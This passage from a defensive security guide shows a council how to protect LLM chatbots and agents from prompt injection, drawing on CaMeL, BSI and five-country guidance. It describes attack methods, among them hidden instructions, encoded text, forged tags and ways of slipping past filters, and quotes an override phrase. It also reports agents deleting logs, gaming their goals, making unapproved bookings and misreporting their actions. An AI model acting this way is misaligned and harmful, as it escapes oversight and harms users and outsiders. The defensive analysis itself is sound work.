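3. When a line requires someone to read the letters, the interpreter gives them to the other LLM. This one has no tools and can only return a result, such as a list.
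4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, it compares these records with policies that the developer has written. One policy might be that text from a case file may go only to people involved in the case.

If a letter contains an instruction to send the whole file to a competitor, the LLM that reads it may try to follow the instruction, but it has no e-mail tool. The program already specifies the recipient and the letter cannot change the program, so the attacker can at most falsify the list.

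The policies matter when the program takes a value from the letter. The officer might ask CaMeL to reply to the address on the letterhead, where the attacker could have put his own. The program would still do what the officer asked, but the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted letter and can block the message or ask the officer to confirm it. The fix for the confused compiler is similar, because there too the software tracks where each value came from.

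Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as office work, bank payments and travel bookings. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84 per cent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure on the same benchmark than three other defences, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". Those defences were tool filtering, which limits the tools before the agent starts; spotlighting, which marks outside text; and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text.

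A loss of seven percentage points is much smaller than the BSI's 2023 warning about functionality suggested. But it is an average over one set of tasks, and the loss is greatest for tasks that depend on instructions in a document. An officer couldn't ask CaMeL to "do whatever the fire inspector asks for in her letter", because the planning LLM has no access to the letter and so can't plan the steps. An assistant that mainly handles such requests could lose most of its value.

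The "provable" guarantee covers only what the program does and where data can go under the policies, so it depends on the policies being right. If the council forgets to restrict who may receive a case file, CaMeL will not add that restriction. It also doesn't stop text in a letter from distorting the summary of that letter, and an officer could make a wrong decision based on that summary. The developer has to maintain the policies, and if they require confirmation too often, officers will start approving without reading.

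*Operationalizing CaMeL* describes a more technical weakness in CaMeL, which writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Some of Python's features make it difficult to check in advance where information will flow, so the paper proposes a simpler language made for security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines systems of several agents, where an injection can pass from one agent to another.

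An organisation can use the idea behind CaMeL without adopting all of it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several simpler designs for different uses. In one, the LLM only selects an action from a fixed list and never receives the result. The council's residents could type a question in their own words, and the LLM would choose "show the status of my case" or "show the rules for extensions". Ordinary code would then fetch and display the answer. No letter would reach the model, so a malicious one couldn't influence its choice, but the chatbot also couldn't summarise letters.

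This is consistent with the advice of David C, who recommends such designs because the model remains confusable. But the designs do make "no fix exists" too broad a reason for accepting a risk. Before the council accepts that a letter might change a case's status, it should ask whether the chatbot could work without letting letters influence that action. If the council buys a finished product, it probably can't rebuild it around CaMeL, but it can ask the supplier which actions can be triggered by outside text and switch off the ones it doesn't need.

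## Filtering inputs, structuring prompts and checking outputs

Even if the council splits its chatbot in two and switches off the riskiest tools, one of the two chatbots must still read applicants' letters to summarise them for case officers. An instruction hidden in a letter could make the model leave something out of the summary. The council can make that less likely by filtering the letters, marking them as outside text and checking what the model returns. The BSI's November 2025 guide, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs: Countermeasures in Practice*, collects such measures, along with limits on access rights.

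The BSI wrote its guide on evasion attacks for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that have decided to run a pre-trained model such as OpenAI's GPT, according to the announcement that Paganini (2025) quotes in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*. The BSI claims only that the countermeasures can make these attacks more difficult or reduce the damage.

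The BSI collected and organized material from public sources. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice from a German crime-prevention congress, the agency also checked that existing tools or software libraries already include the countermeasures. Developers can therefore use them without inventing their own, though a measure available in a library can still be easy to bypass. The BSI doesn't consider its list exhaustive and expects readers to keep up with new attacks through their own research.

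### How the BSI classifies attacks

The BSI distinguishes evasion attacks by six properties. For a malicious letter to the council, they could look like this:

| Property | Question for the team | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What does the attacker want? | A summary that doesn't mention a missing fire certificate |
| Mechanism | How does the text influence the model? | A plain instruction in correct English |
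| Obfuscation | Does the attacker disguise the text, and how? | White letters on a white background |
| Entry point | Where does the text get in? | The application files |
| Affected component | Which part of the system does it attack? | The LLM that writes summaries |
| Attacker's position | What access does the attacker have? | An outsider who can submit documents |

Changing one property of an attack can make a safeguard useless. For example, a filter on incoming letters does not catch an instruction if a member of staff types it into the chat window instead. Computer Weekly's *Jailbreaking*, a German opinion piece, warns about such insiders, including an employee who gets an internal analysis tool to export data without permission.

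*BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a summary of the guide by David Hussain of the hosting company ayedo, describes the mechanisms in more detail. Some attacks use coherent text. The attacker may add a command, tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, give it a role to play or lead it towards the goal over several messages. Other attacks use text that looks meaningless to a person, such as commands in Base64 (which represents data as letters and digits), special characters that disrupt how the model reads the prompt, and adversarial suffixes (which look random but are crafted to change the model's behaviour). Attackers can also hide either kind of text in a file's metadata, in logs or in ZIP archives.

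The difference matters when the council chooses a filter. Software can easily flag a paragraph of Base64 in a planning letter, because architects don't use it in letters. "Please treat the fire certificate as received" will be much harder to flag correctly, because an honest applicant might also write it.

Malicious prompts in plain sentences may also be more common than encoded ones. In August 2026, Cisco's security research team Talos reported on real prompts from people misusing AI tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. The team found no sophisticated encoding. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* quotes the team as saying that most of the time the person wrote "I'm allowed to do this" and the model complied. These people were typing their own prompts, so the finding may not hold for instructions hidden in documents, but it is a reason not to spend the whole budget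 on detecting encoded text.

### Four levels and a baseline

According to Hussain, the BSI arranges its countermeasures on four levels:

| Level | Main measures |
|---|---|
| System and LLM | Filters before and after the model, structured prompts, training the model to resist attacks |
| Data and execution | Sandboxes, least privilege |
| External interaction | Secure design patterns, minimal action privileges for the model |
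| Organisation and management | Labels and reasons for data and actions, procedures for incidents |

The BSI suggests a baseline for organisations that don't know where to begin. The three measures Hussain names from it do not include a filter.

**Model action privilege minimisation (MAPM)** limits the actions the LLM can trigger to those the use case requires. It overlaps with least privilege but isn't quite the same. For example, the council's application may need permission to write to the case database so that officers can save their notes, but under MAPM the LLM still gets no tool for writing to it.

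**Labels and reasoning (LR)** means marking LLM output and making the basis of the LLM's decisions traceable. For example, a summary could carry the label "Written by the chatbot from these four letters", with links to the letters. The label would also stop anyone from mistaking the summary for a staff document if it ends up in the policy folder. The application should compile the list of letters, rather than leaving this to the model, because a manipulated model can give a false reason for what it did.

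**Structured prompts (SP)** keep the developer's instructions and the outside text in separate, marked parts of the prompt.

These three measures protect the council to very different degrees. A team with time for only one should start with MAPM, because it still works after the model has followed an injected instruction. Structured prompts only make the model less likely to follow one. Labels don't stop injections by themselves, but they let an officer trace a strange summary to the letter that caused it.

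### From the use case to a selection

The guide includes use cases that show how to build the countermeasures into a system, and a checklist that leads the reader through the subject step by step. Hussain describes the checklist as the result of a systematic risk analysis. Which measures an organisation then selects depends on its use case, its resources and the risk it is prepared to accept. The council could apply this order to the chatbot that summarises letters:

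1. **Describe the use case.** An officer opens a case and asks for a summary. The chatbot reads text from outsiders and has no access to e-mail, the web or the tool that changes a status.
2. **Describe the likely attacks.** The team fills in the six properties for each. The most plausible attacker is an applicant who wants an officer to overlook a problem.
3. **Apply the baseline.** The council has already removed the tools, so MAPM is mostly done. It still has to label the summaries and mark the letters in the prompt.
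4. **Add measures for what remains.** The main remaining risk is a distorted summary. The team decides to search letters for hidden text and to show officers a list of missing documents straight from the case database, so that they don't have to rely on the summary for it.
5. **Record what it left out.** The council can't retrain a hosted model. It also rejects a filter for violent or sexual content, because such a filter wouldn't notice a missing fire certificate.

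The fourth step includes using ordinary code to compare the documents in a file with those the procedure requires. Nothing written in a letter can make the code skip a required document. Lists of LLM safeguards are unlikely to include this measure, so a team that works only from a checklist could easily choose another filter instead.

### Input filters

An input filter inspects text before it reaches the model, then passes it on, changes it or blocks it. Simple filters search for fixed patterns, such as "ignore your previous instructions". More complex filters use a classifier model trained on examples of attacks, or ask a second LLM whether the text contains instructions.

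Open Security Architecture's *Secure LLM Usage* points out that LLMs take input in natural language, which nobody can formally validate. A filter can therefore only estimate whether a letter is malicious, whereas a web form can fully check that a case number has four digits.

A contest in 2024 showed several ways past such filters. Participants attacked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both very old models by now. Each model had three layers of defence: instructions to the model, a filter written in the programming language Python and a second filter that used an LLM. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the attacks that got through all three fell into four classes:

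- The attacker wrote the request as program code.
- The attacker had the model handle the secret as numbers that stand for characters.
- The attacker split words into pieces, which the model put back together.
- The attacker persuaded the model that the request was part of acceptable debugging or testing.

Developers can counter the first three classes with normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before it is filtered. The software decodes numbers, joins split words and removes unusual formatting. Normalisation does not help against the fourth class, because the sentence is already in plain language and the attack depends on its meaning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore recommends combining normalisation with filters that judge meaning, a more robust model and controls on actions.

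The delay depends on the type of filter. Pattern searches and normalisation take hardly any time. A second LLM used as a filter has to read the whole letter, which can take about as long as reading it for the summary. The council can spare its officers most of this wait by filtering each letter once, when it arrives. It would then have to filter stored letters again whenever it learns of a new kind of attack.

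Because malicious letters are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the council receives 10,000 documents a year, of which 20 are malicious. A filter that detects 90 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will raise 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms will be correct. At five minutes each, the false alarms will take an officer a little over eight hours a year to check, which is manageable. If the filter wrongly flags 10 per cent, they will take more than eighty hours, and officers will probably stop taking alarms seriously long before that point.

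Flagging invisible text is a sensible rule, since an honest applicant has no reason to write in white on white, but it can produce false alarms. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of recognised text to a PDF so that people can search it. The filter would flag many ordinary scans unless it compared the hidden text with what is visible on the page.

The council also has to decide what happens to a letter the filter blocks. If the application silently drops it, a neighbour's objection could be lost because she quoted a suspicious sentence. An attacker may even want the model to refuse. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes how a comment in malicious code can derail an LLM-based scanner by raising a forbidden subject that the model refuses to deal with. A blocked letter should therefore go to an officer, who reads it without the chatbot.

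Finally, a filter has to be where malicious text enters. The security company NVISO (2026) gives the example of a team that builds a support chatbot with retrieval-augmented generation. The team tests the chat window thoroughly, scans the answers for passwords and personal data, and finds no problems. An attacker who can edit the knowledge base then adds a document with a hidden instruction. The document never passes through the chat window, so the filter there can't catch it. Most of the danger at the council is likewise in the application files, so a filter on officers' questions would protect very little.

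If the filter is itself an LLM, a letter could contain instructions addressed to it, so the council also has to restore R27, the manipulation of a model that classifies content, to its list.

### Marking untrusted text

With structured prompts, the application puts outside text in a marked part of the prompt and explains the marking to the model. For example, it might put the text of a letter between an opening and a closing tag and tell the model to summarise everything between them and never treat it as an instruction. Some models have special tokens for this purpose, and they follow the separation better if the developer trained them on it.

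Marking adds only a few words to each prompt, so the delay is negligible. It doesn't block anything, so it raises no false alarms in the usual sense, but it may make a model overcautious. For example, if an officer asks which steps the fire inspector wants the applicant to take, the model might leave out the inspector's instructions because they are instructions. The developer also has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, since another model may process the same tags differently.

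An attacker who knows or guesses the closing tag can write it in his letter, so that the text after it appears to come from the council. The application can prevent this by removing such tags from letters, or by using a new random tag for each request, which the attacker can't predict. Either measure fully prevents forged tags, but the attacker can still write a persuasive sentence between the genuine ones. NCC Group calls an instruction to an LLM "much more a suggestion", and that also applies to the instruction to disregard any instructions between the tags.

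### System prompts

A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, such as the chatbot's task, its tone and what it should refuse. It takes little effort to write and guides the model usefully when users are honest. For example, a council chatbot told to discuss only planning matters will usually decline to write a poem.

A system prompt can't enforce prohibitions or authorisation. The consultancy Kroll gives the example of the instruction "Do not allow users to make modifications to the database", which a successful prompt injection can override if the model has unrestricted access.

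A longer system prompt also gives the model more text to process with every request, and broad prohibitions make it refuse harmless questions. If the council forbids all discussion of individual cases, for example, a resident can't ask about her own. Passwords and other secrets don't belong in a system prompt because, according to the developer guide *LLM Security and Prompt Injection*, users can sometimes recover its text just by asking the model to repeat it.

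### Output checks

An output check inspects what the model produced before the application displays it, stores it or passes it to another program. The strictest checks are on format. If the status tool accepts only an existing case number and one of five values, ordinary code can reject everything else in a fraction of a second. It can also block external images and unknown links. *LLM Security and Prompt Injection* adds that an application must never pass an LLM's text unchecked to a program that would execute it, such as a database interpreter.

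A fixed data format prevents a model from leaking arbitrary text only if it also restricts the values, though the same guide claims that the format is enough. In the 2024 contest, Llama 2 output its secret in valid JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, with each character as a separate entry. The attacker had chosen that format, but a secret could also fit in a field called "comment" in a developer's format.

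Checks that search for particular content are less reliable. GPT-3.5 output its secret as the numbers 107, 100, 75, 71, 121 and 113, which are the character codes for "kdKGyq". A filter searching for "kdKGyq" would have missed it. Developers can also use a classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, which covers 13 categories of unsafe content. This is useful if a public chatbot might produce abuse, but an unjustified "approved" doesn't fall into any of those categories.

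Content checks affect users more than format checks do. Many chatbots display an answer word by word as the model writes it, but if the application has to check the complete answer first, the user sees nothing until the model has finished. False alarms can also make a check unusable. A filter for personal data would flag almost every summary of a planning letter, because planning letters contain names and addresses. The council would instead have to check whether the officer is allowed to see the data.

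A summary that doesn't mention the missing fire certificate would pass all these checks, because it has the right format, contains no links and isn't offensive. To find the omission, a person or a program has to compare the summary with the file.

### User confirmation

The BSI also recommends that the application ask the user for explicit confirmation before acting. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on the identities of AI systems and other software, suggests requiring confirmation for any action that writes data, sends data outside or extends the system's privileges. The residents' chatbot would therefore have to ask before sending an e-mail. Officers using the summarising chatbot would have nothing to confirm, because it does none of these things.

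The user who made the request has one advantage over any filter, because they know what they asked for. An officer who wanted a summary and is asked to confirm closing the case can tell that something is wrong, even if the text contains no suspicious words. But the application has to wait for an answer, and every request to confirm a harmless action is in effect a false alarm. User confirmation also has the same weaknesses as an officer's approval, and it can't protect against a false summary, because there is no action to stop.

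### When several layers help

According to The Decoder, the BSI states in the guide that no single measure fully protects against evasion attacks. The BSI recommends defence in depth, combining several layers of protection so that one may stop what another misses. Hussain adds that the market leaders do the same.

A critic could argue that imperfect filters do harm by creating false confidence. According to Computer Weekly, an attacker needs only one wording that works, and software can search for it automatically. A manager who hears that the chatbot has three filters may also agree to restore its tool for changing a status, in which case the filters would have increased the risk.

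The BSI's answer is that layers make an attack more expensive and limit its damage, even though none of them is complete. How much they help depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. For three filters, the probability that all of them miss a malicious letter is:

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed) × P(third misses, given that both missed)

Suppose each filter misses 10 per cent of malicious letters. If the misses are independent, 0.1 per cent of the letters get past all three. If the council receives 20 malicious letters a year and the model follows the instructions in every one that reaches it, the council would expect one successful attack in fifty years. If all three filters miss the same letters, 10 per cent get through, and the council would expect two successful attacks a year. In that case, the second and third filters add delay and false alarms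 without stopping any more attacks. On the BSI's scale, one attack in fifty years is rare and two a year is frequent.

Real filters are somewhere in between, and an attacker who adapts will look for inputs that get past all of them. A plausible request in ordinary language may well do so, because it contains no code for the pattern search to find and nothing for normalisation to decode. A second LLM may accept it for the same reason the first one does, especially if both are the same model from the same supplier.

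Layers therefore have to differ in how they work. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes an older example from malware detection, the PEberus system, which won the defenders' part of the Microsoft Evasion Competition. PEberus combined several kinds of classifier with a stateful defence, one that takes earlier inputs into account. The contest involved malicious programs, not language, so the example supports the general idea more than any particular chatbot design.

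For LLMs, *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) offers a simple way to look for overlap. It sorts defences by whether they inspect input or output, and by whether they look at the literal text or at its intent. The council's possible layers would fit like this:

| | Literal text | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Search letters for hidden text and Base64 | Have a classifier judge whether a letter gives the chatbot orders |
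| Output | Block external images and unknown links | Have a second LLM compare the summary with the letters |

Two filters in the same box of the table will probably miss many of the same attacks. Filters in different boxes can too. For example, the second LLM has to read the letter that misled the first, so the letter may mislead it as well. The most independent layers aren't in the table because they don't interpret language. Two examples are drawing the list of missing documents from the case database and not providing a tool for changing a status.

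Filters can give organisations false confidence, as the objection says, but that isn't a reason to do without them. The council should first decide which tools the chatbot gets as if there were no filters, then add only the filters whose benefits justify their delay and false alarms. It can leave out a new filter that stops only letters an existing one already stops.

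## Extra steps for applications that act on their own

Until now, an officer or a resident has made each request to the council's chatbots and read the answer. Suppose the council also wants an agent that prepares new planning applications for a decision. The agent would start whenever an application arrives, check the documents, write to the applicant about any that are missing, ask the fire inspector for an opinion, book a site visit and update the case. One application might take three weeks, and no officer would follow every step.

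The council can keep its risk process for this agent, but it has to describe more, look for additional threats and change how it rates them. Agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give detailed advice on this in a joint guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, it is the five countries' first guidance specifically on agent security.

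### What changes in the analysis

The agent has more entry points than a chatbot. The application adds each tool result to the prompt, so an e-mail from the fire inspector's address, a page from the booking system or a message from another agent can contain a prompt injection. Tool descriptions are also entry points, because the model uses them to choose between tools. The inventory therefore needs to list the events that start the agent, its memory, the other agents it exchanges messages with and the descriptions of its tools.

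An agent's memory can preserve the effects of an attack after the letter that contained it is gone. A chatbot can delete a letter's text when the officer closes the session, but an agent that works for three weeks has to keep notes. If a letter makes the agent note that a certain architect's certificates need no checking, that note could affect the architect's next application months later, when nobody has a reason to reread the old letter. The software should store the source and an expiry date with each note, so that staff can delete everything that came from a malicious document. In the joint guide, the agencies count memory as part of the attack surface and want operators to monitor its use, but they give no procedure for cleaning it.

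The agent may also pass part of its task to another agent, along with some of its rights. The team then has to record what each agent can do itself and what it can get other agents to do.

Finally, an agent can act faster than anyone can review its actions. A rough estimate of the damage starts with:

wrong actions before a stop = wrong actions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

If a fault makes the agent send 60 false reminders an hour and an officer checks the log once a day, up to 1,440 could go out before the officer notices. A limit of five an hour would reduce that to 120.

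Errors can also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 67 per cent of the time. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes and sometimes build on them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

A team that rates one tool at a time will miss such problems. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method for finding harm that arises from how parts of a system interact. The team lists the losses it wants to avoid, then works out when it would be unsafe for the agent to take each action, omit it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too early or too late. For example, marking a file as complete is usually harmless, but if the agent does it before the neighbours' deadline for objections, an officer may decide the case too soon,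 even though every tool worked correctly and nobody attacked the system.

### The joint guide and its measures

The guide appears under two dates because the NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and Australia on 1 May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued its own edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July. The wording differs slightly, but both editions tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

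The agencies sort the risks into five groups and the measures into four phases. They address the design phase to developers, the development phase to developers and vendors, and the last two phases to vendors and operators. They don't match each measure to a risk, so a team has to do that itself. One possible matching, with a few measures from each phase, is:

| Risk group | Design | Development | Deployment | Operation |
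|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Give each agent its own identity and minimal rights | Stop agents from changing their own rights | Extend access in stages | Issue credentials only when a privileged action needs them |
| Design and configuration | Separate agents by function | Allow only approved tools and versions | Isolate high-risk agents | Check authorisation at every request |
| Behaviour | Set firm limits on planning | Search for loopholes with red teaming | Write explicit "do-not-do" rules | Compare current goals with approved ones |
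| Structure | Control each handover between agents | Test several agents together | Keep partial service when a part fails | Limit resource use and check tool responses |
| Accountability | Build in points for human control and audit | Log actions by default | Name who owns the risk | Compare agents' reports with independent logs |

### Privilege, identity and delegated rights

In the guide's example, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save time, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its results. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can use all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show only a trusted agent's activity, so the attack takes longer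 to detect.

Least privilege would limit the damage here, as it would for a chatbot. Each agent also needs its own identity. If the planning agent logs in with an officer's account, the council can't tell from the log which of them changed a case. If several agents share a key, the council can't block one without blocking the rest.

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates to prove its identity to other systems. A registry lists the approved agents and their roles, and the systems refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. An agent receives the credential for a privileged action just before it needs it. If the credential expires after a few minutes, a thief can do less with it than with a permanent password.

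Delegation needs similar limits. Suppose the planning agent asks a booking agent to arrange a site visit for case 2417. The council could allow the following:

rights passed on = rights of the planning agent that the subtask also needs

The booking agent could read one address and create one calendar entry, and its permission would end on Friday. The agencies want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. They also want agents to need approval before delegating.

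The booking agent may have wider rights than the planning agent, such as access to every officer's calendar. The planning agent, or an attacker who controls it, could then use those rights by sending the booking agent a request. To prevent this, the calendar system would have to check both agents' permissions. As with the chatbot, this check wouldn't reveal that a letter had prompted a permitted request.

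### Design and configuration

The next example is an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its permissions, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker who compromises the component can use sensitive account functions that should need a new check each time, because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions. The attacker can also reach the billing and refund agents, which run in the same poorly separated environment.

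Outdated permissions are a greater problem for a three-week task than for a ten-second question. If a case moves to another department on Tuesday, a permission the planning agent received on Monday should no longer work. The agencies recommend a central service that checks identity and authorisation at each request. This adds some delay, and the agent can't work when the service is down. The system should still refuse requests until the service returns, because a late site visit is better for the council than an unauthorised change to a case.

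### Behaviour

In the guide's example for behaviour, an organisation has an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere in the file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The employee isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent's own permissions allow the deletion.

A better-behaved model might refuse an instruction to delete logs, but the organisation shouldn't depend on that. Two of the agencies' measures would protect the logs even if the model obeyed: running agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve every request to delete one.

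An agent can also cause harm while pursuing a legitimate goal. The agencies describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. This is specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. If the council measured its agent by the number of incomplete files, the agent might mark them as complete without finishing them.

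GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a real incident in Australia in which a user's AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo that. The person harmed had never used the assistant, so a risk analysis has to consider outsiders as well as the agent's users and owner.

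The agencies recommend explicit rules about what an agent must not do, and hard limits it can't override. The council should build these limits into the case database where it can, for example by having the database reject a "complete" status while a required document is missing. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so good test results aren't enough to justify removing the limits.

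### Structure

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the guide's scenario, a small flaw in the software that coordinates several agents leads them to keep replanning and passing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some parts fail, and an agent invents a result that others accept as true. One agent then chooses a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises a second agent. The instructions spread because the agents trust each other, and the attacker reaches the organisation's document store.

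The threat list should have a separate entry for how agents choose tools. An attacker can publish a tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's, or give it a persuasive description, which makes agents more likely to choose it. The council can prevent much of this by allowing only approved tools and versions, and by writing the descriptions itself in a fixed format. Limits on computing time and tool calls also help against endless replanning, whether a fault or an attacker causes it.

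The agencies' advice on having agents check one another is less convincing. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But agents built on the same model may all accept the same misleading letter, just as similar filters may miss the same attack. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit such consensus mechanisms. A check against the case database would be more independent than a third agent's opinion.

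### Accountability

In the last example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. Separate agents handle planning, retrieval and execution, and each has only a partial log. The organisation can't tell which agent or design decision caused the error, and it struggles to show that it followed its own rules. Running the task again may not help, because an agent can act differently even when the prompt looks identical.

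The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents, including the tools they used and the information they retrieved. For the planning agent, a single case number should be enough to find the letter that arrived, the agent's notes, the subtask it passed on and the entry it changed. Such logs can become too large for anyone to read, so the agencies also advise storing them efficiently and combining automated analysis with human review.

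Ordinary software should log the agent's actions, because the agencies warn that agents may misrepresent what they did. The agencies also want tools that reveal the reasoning behind decisions, so the agent's own explanation can appear beside the log but can't replace it. The council also has to name a person who is responsible for wrong results, since a log doesn't establish who that is.

### The order of adoption

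The agencies advise organisations to ask whether they need an agent before adopting one, and to consider other solutions, including dropping low-value processes. For example, if the council's web form rejected incomplete applications, much of the work of chasing missing documents would disappear. The guide's appendix lists ordinary security measures that should be in place first, such as strong authentication, short-lived credentials and a tested incident plan.

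The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security framework. Agents run on the same networks and software as other systems, so they face many of the same threats. A separate AI committee at the council might approve the agent without knowing that the IT department had left an old account open. The agencies concede that rules designed for people don't always suit agents. A yearly review of access rights may be enough for staff, but it is too infrequent for an agent whose tools change every month.

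Deployment should start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and expand only when evaluations support it. The council could first have the agent list missing documents for an officer to check. If officers found few mistakes over several months, the agent could draft letters, and later send reminders from a fixed template. If mistakes increased, the council would go back a stage. The people who design or operate the system must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself from approval.

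The agencies don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", although their approach depends on these words. A strict reading of the limit rules out the council's agent, because planning files contain personal data. Yet the same guide contains measures for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for such actions. The council could define a task as low-risk if it falls in the lowest category of the risk matrix and someone can reverse the consequences of a mistake. To avoid sensitive data, it could give the agent only a list of document types and dates. Council software would have to create this list, because an applicant could put an instruction in a file name.

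The agencies prefer reversibility and containment to efficiency, so the council would keep the half-hour delay on e-mails even after the agent has sent a thousand correct ones. The council should also repeat the risk analysis each time it expands the agent's rights.

### Containment during tests

The agencies advise testing agents in a sandbox before production. This is safe only if the sandbox contains the agent or the agent can do little harm outside it. AI models had already acted without authorisation in the incidents that prompted the NCSC's August advice, and the US agencies' October practices cover training and evaluation, so an agent may be dangerous before it goes into service.

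The council should therefore rate the risk of a test as if the agent might reach everything the test environment can connect to. It can use invented applicants, withhold passwords that work on live systems and block unnecessary connections. In follow-up advice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions live monitoring, alerts and ways to interrupt an agent. The council should be able to stop the agent from outside, for example by cancelling its credentials, because the model processes a message telling it to stop as more text and may not obey it.

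### Singapore, Germany and France

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also has advice specific to agents, in an addendum on securing agentic AI. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's addendum on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the agency announced the final version on 17 June, after a public consultation in 2025. The agency's own page, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), still describes the addendum as out for consultation, so readers should check which version they have.

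The addendum supplements Singapore's 2024 guidelines and companion guide with voluntary measures for system owners. An organisation that already uses Singapore's short procedure can therefore keep it and add the measures for agents. The five-country guide also covers developers and vendors. Its scenarios help a team find threats, but the team needs its own procedure for rating them.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore has also published an *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and control through a messaging app. The agency tells individuals not to install it on devices with sensitive data, to run it under an account with limited permissions and to require human approval for irreversible actions. These instructions are easier for a small office to follow than a long general guide, though they cover far less.

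According to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*, the BSI was still preparing its criteria for agents when a spokesperson described them to a news agency, although the headline says it had issued guidelines. In the BSI's 2026 podcast episode *Agentic AI*, guest Benjamin Bechtloff of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS recommends that a person confirm any action with real-world consequences. He bought a separate computer for his own experiments with OpenClaw. His recommendation is expert advice, not an official BSI requirement.

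ANSSI's publications page, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, lists two technical guides, one on the risk-based approach and one on generative AI, but none specifically on agents. The threat overview from CERT-FR (2026), the French government's incident response centre, also covers only generative AI. French organisations can still apply ANSSI's 2024 rule that an AI system must not carry out critical actions automatically. That rule is clearer than a general call for caution, and it covers most of what the council would worry about in an agent.

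### Choosing among more than 100 recommendations

Mayer Brown counts over 100 recommendations in the joint guide. The guide doesn't rank them within each phase, so staff training appears as prominently as cryptographic proof that an agent's code is unmodified. A small organisation could reasonably object that it can't follow them all. If each took two working days, 100 would occupy one employee for most of a year.

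The objection is fair, but part of the list isn't meant for the council. An organisation that buys a finished agent can't train its model on simulated attacks, for example, but it can ask the supplier about that training. The agencies also set priorities outside the lists. In its announcement, the Australian Cyber Security Centre reduces the advice to low-risk tasks, gradual deployment, strict privileges, monitoring, strong identities, human oversight and existing security frameworks. A blog post by the UK's NCSC, which New Business republished, emphasises starting small and applying established controls from the outset.

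These summaries still don't tell the council what to do on Monday. It could begin with measures that work after the agent has obeyed an attacker:

1. Remove tools and rights the task doesn't need.
2. Give the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials.
3. Require approval for actions nobody can reverse.
4. Keep logs the agent can't change, and a way to stop it from outside.

After that, the council should add a measure only if doing so lowers the rating of a risk on its own list. The guide is more useful as a source of possible measures than as a checklist to complete. Mayer Brown notes that the guide may influence what regulators expect, so the council should also write down why it left a measure out.

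### Caution and benefits

The agencies say agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, but they don't quantify the benefit. Ordinary software can often do such work already, without the risk of prompt injection. An agent is more useful where the input varies, as in applicants' letters, but an attacker can hide instructions in such input. The agencies' limit therefore excludes some of the uses for which an organisation would most want an agent.

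A cautious deployment can still save time. Suppose the council receives 3,000 applications a year and the agent saves ten minutes on each, or 500 hours in total. If an officer spends four minutes checking each result, the council still saves 300 hours. Dropping the check would save another 200, but the council would have to accept mistakes that an officer might have caught. Checking a weekly sample may be enough for letters about missing drawings, but the extra hours saved are a poor reason to stop checking changes to a case's legal status.

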